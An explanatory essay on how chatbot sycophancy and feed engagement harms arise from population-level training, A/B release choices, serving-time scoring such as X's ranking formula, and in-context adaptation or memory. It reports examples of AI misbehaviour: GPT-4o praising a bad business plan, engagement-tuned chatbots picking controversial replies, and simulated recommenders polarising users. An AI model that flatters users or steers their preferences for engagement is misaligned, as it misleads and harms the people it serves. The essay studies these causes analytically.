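# Population-level training and within-conversation adaptation as separate causes of harm from chatbots and feeds

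## Where a system can adapt to its users

Chatbots and social media feeds adapt to the people who use them. A feed ranks posts separately for each person who opens it. A chatbot responds to what its user has just typed, and its maker has usually also trained it on the reactions of many earlier users. Critics complain that both products hold people's attention, or tell people what they want to hear, in ways that harm them. Researchers call one form of this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. This behavior can arise in two ways. In population-level optimization, a company changes a model, or chooses which version to release, to raise a score averaged over many users. In within-conversation adaptation, the model itself stays the same but behaves differently because of what someone has said to it.

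In April 2025 a Reddit user showed ChatGPT a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". The reply, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on a blog, called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius", and by the user's account ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it. ChatGPT was running a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. Someone who sees only the reply cannot tell where the flattery came from. Training on many users' ratings may have made the model more likely to praise everyone. OpenAI may have tested two versions of the model and released the more flattering one because the test users liked it. Software may have generated several replies and shown the one with the highest predicted score for this user. The user's excitement a few messages earlier may have made the reply more enthusiastic. Or the product may have given the model a stored note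 that this person responds well to encouragement.

### Weights, context and policy

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training sets the weights. A computer measures how well the model does on some examples, works out how to adjust each weight to improve the result, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer someone's question. In ordinary products, the weights do not change during inference. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model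 in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

The context, which is the text the model reads before replying, changes from one reply to the next. It holds the maker's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the product inserts. The model has no other record of the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the developer's software must by default send the full conversation history with every request. To answer the tenth message, the model has to read the first nine again. Developers can also write some of Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves.

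Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a word for the rule that leads from a situation to an action: the policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the context as the situation and the reply as the action. With θ (theta) standing for the weights, the policy of a chatbot is

π_θ(reply | context)

which reads: the probability of this reply, given this context, for a model with weights θ. The notation separates two places where people's data can enter. θ comes from many people's data, and everyone who uses a given version shares it. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* the company put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week and conceded that a single default personality could not suit them all. The context comes mostly from this user. It does not come wholly from the user, because the maker's instructions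 are in there too. GPT-4o's instructions in April 2025 told it to adapt to the user's tone over the course of the conversation, as Willison (2025) noted in another post, though OpenAI later said that a related line about matching the user's "vibe" had not caused the flattery.

Suppose a user opens a chat by sending a bad business plan and nothing else, and π_θ gives a glowing reply with a probability of 20 percent and a candid one with a probability of 80 percent. About one in five such users will get the glowing reply by chance, without any adaptation during the chat. This alone makes a single screenshot of a glowing reply weak evidence that the system adapted to the user.

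### Rewards and engagement

A reward signal is the score that training pushes a model to raise. It can come from thumbs-up clicks, paid raters' judgments, or an automatic check that an answer is correct. OpenAI combines several signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies among the things the company tries to capture, and adds that the balance between the signals shapes the model's behaviour.

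People cannot rate every reply a model writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to stand in for them. This is a separate model that takes a context and a reply and puts out one number, a prediction of how well people would rate the reply. OpenAI used one to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The usual raw material is a pile of comparisons: a person sees two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the standard version that Liu and colleagues set out, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

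P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being picked over the other, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that these predictions match the markers' choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a high score means that the people who did the marking would probably have picked that reply over a lower-scoring one, not that the reply is good for anyone.

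Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, replies, session length and return visits. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines it as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Engineers like such scores because every post in a feed yields one at once, while a company's larger aims, such as revenue or contented users, are hard to trace back to any one post. For chatbots, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) uses the average number of messages a user sends per session and the share of users who are active on a given day after their first conversation, typically the thirtieth. A thumbs-up is also a click, but it records approval. Approval doesn't always come with more use, since a user may like a short, complete answer and close the app.

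### Five routes to the same reply

Training on ratings changes θ. The model writes replies to a large pool of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a computer shifts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. In the simplest case, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works through, the calculation is the same as for ordinary training on text, except that each reply counts in proportion to its reward. The quantity that training pushes up is an average,

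E[ r(context, reply) ], over contexts from many people and replies drawn from π_θ

usually minus a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from where it started. No term in this average refers to the particular person who will later bring a plan for novelty gifts. If raters favour praise a little on the whole, the 20 percent in the example might rise to 50 percent for everybody, including people who would have marked praise down. What training leaves behind is a disposition, a tendency held in the weights that shows up across many users' conversations.

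A release decision can have the same effect even without training on ratings. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before it releases a model, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Suppose version A praises bad plans 20 percent of the time and version B does so 50 percent of the time, for some accidental reason such as a different mix of training texts. If B's group clicks thumbs-up more often and the company releases B, every user gets B's weights. Engagement can also influence this decision unnoticed, because the company may choose a version for its longer sessions even if session length was never part of the model's reward signal.

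Both of these processes run between conversations, at very different speeds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has said that most other providers normally go a few months between releases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into reward signals and releases new weights as often as every five hours. Each cycle still pools billions of tokens from many users, so someone who chats for twenty minutes will nearly always be using the same weights at the end as at the start.

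In serving-time scoring, the software scores several candidates and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing θ. Feeds work this way, including X, which has published the code it uses to rank posts. For chatbots the simplest version is best-of-N sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as drawing N replies from the model, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the highest-scoring one. In the example, the model on its own produces a glowing reply 20 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of four candidates is glowing is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If the reward model always scores praise above candour, the user sees praise 59 percent of the time. More candidates take more computation, and each extra one raises that chance by less than the last. Irvine and colleagues applied the method in a companion app run by Chai Research, with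 a reward model trained on signs of engagement. That reward model learned from many users' behaviour, but it scores text from the current user's conversation.

In an ordinary chat, the context changes while θ stays the same. After ten messages, the user has mentioned a resignation letter, named the company and criticized people who doubt the plan. The policy may now give the glowing reply a probability of 70 percent because its input is different. A user who asks for the harshest possible criticism may instead push the probability well below 20 percent. These shifts happen from one message to the next and disappear when the user opens a new chat, unless the product has memory.

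Memory carries the effect into new chats. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process a year later that also draws on past chats and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected email as other possible sources, depending on the plan and region. The product adds whatever it selects from these sources to the context. A note that the user is launching a gift business and dislikes negativity could therefore produce the 70 percent figure in reply to the first message of a new chat. The software has to choose relevant notes while the user waits, but this is different from scoring replies for engagement.

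| Route | What changes | Whose data drive the change | How fast it happens | Is a score computed while the user waits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | The weights, θ | Many users and paid raters, pooled | Hours at the fastest, more often weeks or months | No |
| Release decision after an A/B test | Which version of θ the company serves | The test groups, averaged | At each release | No |
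| Serving-time scoring | Which candidate the user sees | Many users' past behaviour trains the scorer; this user's conversation or history is its input | Within a single reply or page load | Yes, for each candidate |
| Course of the conversation | The context | This user, alongside the maker's instructions | From one message to the next | No |
| Stored memories | The context of later conversations | This user's past chats, notes and files | Between conversations; the product may update what it remembers as time passes, and the user can correct or delete it | Not for replies, though software may rank notes by relevance |

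The routes also affect one another. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. The same excited messages can then change the model's replies to their author immediately, through the context, and its replies to other users some months later, through training that updates θ.

### Working toward engagement, or shaped by something that did

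A deployed chatbot may work toward engagement during a conversation, or it may only have been shaped by a process that did. It works toward engagement if its choice of reply depends on the reply's expected effect on this user's engagement. A radio jingle that beat nine others in listener tests holds attention very well, but the recording doesn't respond to whether anyone is listening. A chatbot that learned a habit of praise in training may be similar. A chatbot with a scorer that predicts session length and picks replies accordingly does work toward engagement, because it makes the calculation during the conversation and for this user.

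A system without a separate scorer may still take account of how the user will react. Training can in principle produce a policy that does this through a calculation inside θ that no engineer put there. A maker can also instruct the system, in its context, to keep the user talking.

A chatbot that works toward engagement should change tactics when flattery stops holding a user's attention, while one that only has a habit of praise should keep praising even as the user loses interest. This difference affects which harms to expect and which tests would detect them. How to remove the behavior also depends on its source. Switching off a scorer or deleting a memory does not change a disposition in the weights, and retraining the weights may do little if a scorer still picks the most flattering candidate reply.

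## Scoring posts or replies for one user at the moment of use

Each time someone opens a social media feed, software picks a few dozen posts to show them. People write roughly 400 million posts a day on X, formerly Twitter, and a user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. X has published much of the code that selects posts for its default feed, For You, so outsiders can follow almost line by line how it scores posts when a user opens the feed. A few chatbot developers have used the same method to choose replies.

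### How X ranks posts

X published the current version of this code on January 20, 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes a promise by Elon Musk, who controls X, to repeat the release every four weeks. Substantial updates came on May 15 and August 13. X's (2026) notes accompanying the May update describe each stage of the process, and the August update added the numbers that the ranking actually uses.

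When a user opens the feed, the software looks up what they have recently liked, answered or shared, and which accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates from two main sources, a store of recent posts by followed accounts and a search through posts by everyone else. For that search, a model turns the user's history and each post into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, all the same length. Multiplying the user's list by a post's list position by position and adding the products gives a rough measure of how well the post fits the user, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code by a writer who traced it with the help of AI, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

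A model called Phoenix then estimates how this user would react to each remaining post. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network inside nearly all current chatbots, and X adapted its design from the language model Grok-1. It gives a probability to each action the user might take on a post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, opening a photo, following or muting the author, or reporting it, much as a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. X's notes from May list 15 such actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, a few of which are amounts, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking.

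A sum turns the predictions into one score:

score = Σ coefficient × P(action)

X calls these coefficients "weights", but they are constants that X writes into a configuration file, separate from the weights inside Phoenix. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, lists the coefficients in the August release. A like has a coefficient of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" has a coefficient of −43.2, muting the author −58.8, and reporting the post −234.

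The score adds 0.5 times the chance that this viewer will like a post and subtracts 234 times the chance that they will report it. The number of reports the post has already received is not part of the sum. Some readers instead divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation to the code a day after the release. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a small coefficient it would have no visible effect on the score. If a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005.

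The software adjusts these scores before it shows any posts. If an author already has k posts higher in the list, the next one's score is multiplied by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, so the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. One post by a little-known author may move up to around fifteenth place, and the software also separates similar posts. It keeps the top 50, drops those that fail a last check for spam, violence and similar problems, and shows 35. If the user refreshes within three minutes, the software may reuse the existing scores, so a new like may have no effect until the next full ranking.

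### One formula, two users

A simplified version uses three actions with invented coefficients: 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for muting the author. Ana and Ben open their feeds, and the candidate posts include a political quarrel and a recipe.

| User and post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(mute) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ana, recipe | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
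| Ben, quarrel | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Ben, recipe | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

For Ana and the quarrel, the sum is 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.35. She is four times as likely to like the recipe as the quarrel, but the quarrel still comes first because there is a one-in-ten chance that she will join in. Ben sees the recipe first, mostly because there is a one-in-fifty chance that the quarrel will make him mute its author.

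The predictor learned from millions of people's behaviour what users with a history like Ana's tend to do with a post like this one. Her own history determines which of those learned patterns applies, so she can change her feed without any retraining. If she mutes a few quarrelsome accounts, those actions enter the history that the model reads next time. In X's case, what the model learns in training isn't entirely shared across users, because Phoenix also holds some learned numbers for each one. Other people's reactions can also affect Ana through later predictions. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted.

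The coefficients matter as much as the predictions. With X's real coefficients for these three actions, Ana's quarrel falls to −0.06 and her recipe gets 0.09, so she would see the recipe first even though the predictions about her haven't changed. (A 1 percent chance of a mute is probably much too high for a real post. At 0.1 percent, the quarrel would rank first again, by 0.47 to 0.09.) A company can make everybody's feed more or less quarrelsome by changing one coefficient, without learning anything new about its users.

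### What X has changed since, and what it keeps private

In October 2026 Musk announced two more models. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that one is meant to predict more accurately how long a user will look at a post, and the other to find posts the user is likely to read to the end. X has not said how much influence either will have. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

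Viewing time has played a growing role since 2023, when Twitter first published a ranking formula. That formula apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* considered this a strength, because people slow down to stare at things they would never choose to share. It also approved of the formula's large negative coefficients, which let users steer the feed away from what they don't want. X has kept large negative coefficients.

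Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X is withholding the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers can't study them. More important for Ana and Ben, the release doesn't reveal what X's own copy of Phoenix, the scoring system, has learned about real users. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's claim that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix on their own before the release. But the code comes with synthetic data and scaled-down settings for such experiments, and a copy trained on invented users can show only how the ranking works. An inventory called *What's missing* lists the live model's weights, the advertising auction and the way X assembles a user's history among the omissions.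 Its writer is anonymous, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Antipov found.

What the live model has learned could matter a great deal. A comment published in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) after the January release argued that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because it is enough if the model has learned from past reactions that anger keeps people on the platform. The published formula is compatible with that claim and its opposite, since it adds up the predictions in the same way whatever they are. Settling the question requires examining the feeds people actually receive.

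### What people get when reactions decide

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which protects against choosing the most striking results afterwards. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, with the two sets in random order. Each person judged both sets, so differences between people can't account for the results.

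The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Among political posts, 62 percent of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the chronological ones, and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38 percent. Reading the ranked posts also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

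The participants had not asked for this, at least when it came to politics. Asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, they rated the ranked posts as a whole very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but the ranked political posts lower, by 0.18. Ana is in the same situation in the table. The quarrel ranks first because she is predicted to reply to it, and the score does not measure whether she is glad to have seen it.

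Ranking posts by what people say they want also has drawbacks. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty posts this way. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Twitter's own ranking had shown people more of those posts than the chronological feed did, at 16 percent of political posts compared with 11 percent. The audit measured reactions to single posts, not lasting changes in attitude. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, published in 2023, found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other side over up to three months.

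Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what they get. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values the users reported holding. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones that the ranking promoted ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but replies barely did, and among Democrats replies ran slightly against them, presumably because people often reply to argue.

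A feed that gives replies a high coefficient would then learn to show people posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues present this as a mechanism still to be tested, and the evidence on individual reactions is thin, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly and still conflicted with Democrats'. Both teams studied versions of the ranking older than the one X published in 2026. In the 2026 version, though, a reply still has ten times the coefficient of a like, and the reply coefficient is 20 for original posts by people who follow each other.

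In October 2026, Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) introduced Facebook tools that let users type what they want to see more or less of and that change their recommendations within the same session. The ranking system still infers interests from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, and adds the typed request to them. Meta, unlike X, has not published the kind of numbers that determine how far one typed sentence can outweigh years of clicks.

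### The next reaction and the long run

X's published score is based on a user's likely reaction to one post. The score doesn't rise if the post would make the user easier to engage next month. Seeing a steady supply of quarrels may still change the user in that way, but the ranker wouldn't choose a quarrel for that reason.

Reinforcement learning can produce a different kind of recommender. Instead of the next reaction, training can aim to raise the total of all later use:

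E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the use that follows the first recommendation, r₂ the use that follows the second, and so on. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later use counts. With this target, a recommendation can score well by changing the person who receives it.

Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of recipes and 20 percent of outraged political posts, but acquires a taste for the outraged posts after seeing twenty of them and clicks on 50 percent from then on. A ranker that maximises only the chance of the next click will always show recipes, which yields 30 clicks on average over a hundred recommendations. Showing outraged posts from the start yields 44 on average: 4 from the first twenty posts and 40 from the other eighty. Whether training favours outraged posts depends on the discount factor, γ. At 0.9, the discounted total is about 3.0 for recipes and 2.4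 for outraged posts, so training favours recipes. At 0.99, the totals are about 19 and 26, so it favours outraged posts. The further ahead a recommender's target reaches, the more worthwhile it is to give up some clicks now to change the user.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated recommenders trained for long-run engagement and found that these had an incentive to move users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. The researchers then trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender, and penalized shifts that went too far from a baseline they considered safe, such as how preferences would have changed without the system's interference. The penalized recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced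 engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), simulated a recommender of political content. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize its simulated users with early recommendations, which made its later ones more reliably successful.

In simulations like these, the researchers have to assume how a user responds to what they see, just as I invented the figure of 50 percent without measuring anyone's taste for outrage.

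The results show what a long-run target rewards if people change as assumed, but a simulation can't establish how easily real users change.

Long-run training has been used in practice. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019) describes a YouTube recommender that Google engineers trained by reinforcement learning and tested on live traffic. The reward for a recommendation included the user's activity over the following hours. That period is long enough to favour a video that leads to more viewing the same evening, but much too short to reward a change of political outlook that takes months.

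A company can also select for long-run effects without reinforcement learning. If X tested two sets of coefficients on random groups of users and kept the set that brought more people back after three months, that set might have done better because it changed those people. The ranker would still add up predicted reactions to single posts, but the A/B test would have selected for long-run effects.

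Later researchers have found it hard to say which changes in preference a system should avoid causing. People's tastes shift, and someone who has come to love opera may be grateful for the recommendations that led there. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change, such as judging it by the person's original wishes or by their later ones. Each definition either leaves room for unwanted influence or restricts the system so much that it can do little of use.

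### Choosing among a chatbot's replies

A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, while a chatbot has to write its own candidates. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which generates several replies and picks the highest-scoring one, in Chai Research's companion app, where people chat with invented characters.

The reward model was trained on the app's records of what users did after each reply, such as whether they continued the conversation, so nobody had to rate replies by hand. A label based on whether the conversation continues reflects later behaviour than the chance of a like does, and it can favour a reply that ends on a cliffhanger over one that settles the matter.

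Irvine and colleagues tested the method in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users. With GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30 percent. These are large effects for a method that didn't change the model's weights. But GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, and many of the rejected replies were probably dull or incoherent. Conversations can get longer because replies are better, because they make it harder to leave, or both, and neither measure can distinguish between these causes.

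In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues trained scorers on several signals from past conversations with BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. The signals included how long users' answers were, how long the conversation went on, and whether the user's next message sounded positive. The researchers had the chatbot generate several replies, let each scorer choose one, and asked people to judge the results. The chosen replies were generally better than the original chatbot's. But the scorer that favoured long conversations picked more controversial or unfriendly replies, while scorers that favoured positive reactions picked fewer. The same model generated the candidates in each case, so the choice of signal made the difference. Similarly, a ranking on Twitter that rewarded reactions showed users more anger.

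Best-of-N sampling, in which a scorer picks one of N replies produced by the model, can make a reply at most N times as likely as it was before. If the model writes a guilt-inducing goodbye once in a thousand replies, a scorer that rates such goodbyes highest and picks from four candidates can raise the rate to about four in a thousand. Training on the same scores has no such limit and can make a rare reply common. A feed's ranker can have a much larger effect than a chatbot's scorer because it picks from thousands of posts by people who are themselves competing for attention.

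### Whether general assistants do this

There is no public evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any other general assistant generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest predicted engagement. Both chatbot studies date from 2023. Chai's *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the app picks one of several language models at random to write each reply, with no engagement score at that step. Companies that run companion apps publish little about how they choose replies today, so the absence of newer examples is weak evidence that they don't score replies for engagement.

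Developers of general assistants have reason to avoid this method because it takes more computation and delays replies. Writing four candidate replies takes about four times as much computation as writing one. The extra computation is small for a companion chatbot's two-sentence message but large for a long report. Assistants also usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, but a system that compares finished replies has to keep the user waiting until the last candidate is complete. A developer who wants more engaging replies can instead train the model on the same scores, which requires most of the extra computation only once.

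Developers use similar methods for other purposes. When Anthropic announced Claude 4 in May 2025, some of its best results on a programming test came from sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke existing tests, and using a scoring model to choose among the rest. That model was meant to pick out working code, but the procedure would run the same way with one that scored engagement or persuasiveness.

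OpenAI came closer to how a feed works with GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025 with a router that decided which of several models should answer a message. The company said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and whether answers were correct. People's past behaviour therefore influenced a choice made for one user at the moment of use. But the router chose a model before any reply existed, and the signals OpenAI named were about approval and correctness. It did not mention session length or return visits.

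## How ratings from many users shape one chatbot

Companies that train chatbots on their users' ratings also use other reward signals, and they have to decide how much weight to give each one. A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that a paid rater would mark down for being wrong. The weights the company chooses affect everyone who uses that version of the chatbot.

### A small change in the mix

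Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The main reward signal, which here covers correctness, paid raters' judgments and everything else except users' clicks, gives the candid reply 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60. A reward model that predicts thumbs-up clicks gives them 0.50 and 0.75. If thumbs-up makes up a share w of the total, the combined scores are

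candid: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.50w = 0.70 − 0.20w

flattering: 0.60(1 − w) + 0.75w = 0.60 + 0.15w

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.35w exceeds 0.10, that is, when the thumbs-up share w is above about 29 percent. Below that, training makes flattery rarer, even though users prefer it. If the main signal gave the flattering reply only 0.40, the threshold would rise to about 55 percent.

Crossing the threshold doesn't make every reply flattering, because training usually includes a penalty for straying from the model's starting point. If training runs until it can't improve the total any further, the odds of flattery change by a simple rule:

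odds after = odds before × e^(gap / β)

The gap is the flattering reply's combined score minus the candid reply's, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the model initially flatters 20 percent of the time and that β is 0.02.

| Share of thumbs-up | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 5% |
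| 30% | 0.64 | 0.645 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 65% |

As the share rises from 20 to 40 percent, flattery goes from one reply in twenty to about two in three. Real training stops earlier and is messier, but there too a modest, seemingly harmless adjustment to the mix can change the chatbot's manner a great deal.

The 0.75 for flattery is also an average. Three quarters of users might rate the flattering reply at 0.90 and the rest at 0.30, yet both groups get flattery equally often unless the context reveals who is writing. (A model can also learn to tell such groups apart, which creates other problems.)

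Habits can spread to users whose conversations the reward never applied to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI found that a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured replies with those words in 76 percent of the datasets it checked. Nerdy replies were 2.5 percent of the total but contained two thirds of all goblin mentions, making such mentions roughly 80 times as common in Nerdy replies as in others. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions, to which the reward had never applied. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins and gremlins even more, and OpenAI found many such mentions in the texts it had trained that model on.

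That reward was based on OpenAI's idea of a nerdy style, not on users' clicks. But if users reward warm replies about a breakup, the same kind of spread could make the model warmer when it discusses their business plans.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on its users' preferences long before the version that praised the "shit on a stick" plan. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe the method in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story that Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies to the same question, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that had a lot of this training did little better on tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a website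 where visitors compare answers from two models.

ChatGPT's daily users also increased, and one person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. ChatGPT was growing for many reasons at the time, and daily user counts can't separate them. The reported method trained the model on people's choices between replies, with no mention of a reward for getting users to come back. If the account is right, training for approval raised engagement anyway. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

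For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They gave the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees quoted in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

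Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI acknowledged on May 2 that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI has an obvious interest in its version, and the employees spoke anonymously. According to both, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and it released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

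The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints began right away. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it puts at the start of the context. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but the flattering weights were still in use. On Monday the company started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

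Test users liked a model that the public mocked within two days. One possible reason is that an A/B test averages everyone's clicks, while the loudest critics may be a small minority. Another is that test users were rating praise of their own ideas, and praise probably looks more ridiculous in a screenshot of somebody else's chat.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about "the last couple of" updates, so he can't have meant HH alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*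 reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after protests, and retired it on February 13, 2026.

OpenAI's explanation of the flattery fits the arithmetic above. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

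A company can cause this without giving thumbs-up a larger share. Suppose the main signal has 75 percent of the total and thumbs-up has 25 percent, and the candid reply wins. The company then adds a third signal, say for using recent facts, and takes its 20 percent share from the main signal, which falls to 55 percent. The main and thumbs-up signals together now give the candid reply 0.510 and the flattering one 0.518. The third signal scores both replies equally, so the flattering reply wins.

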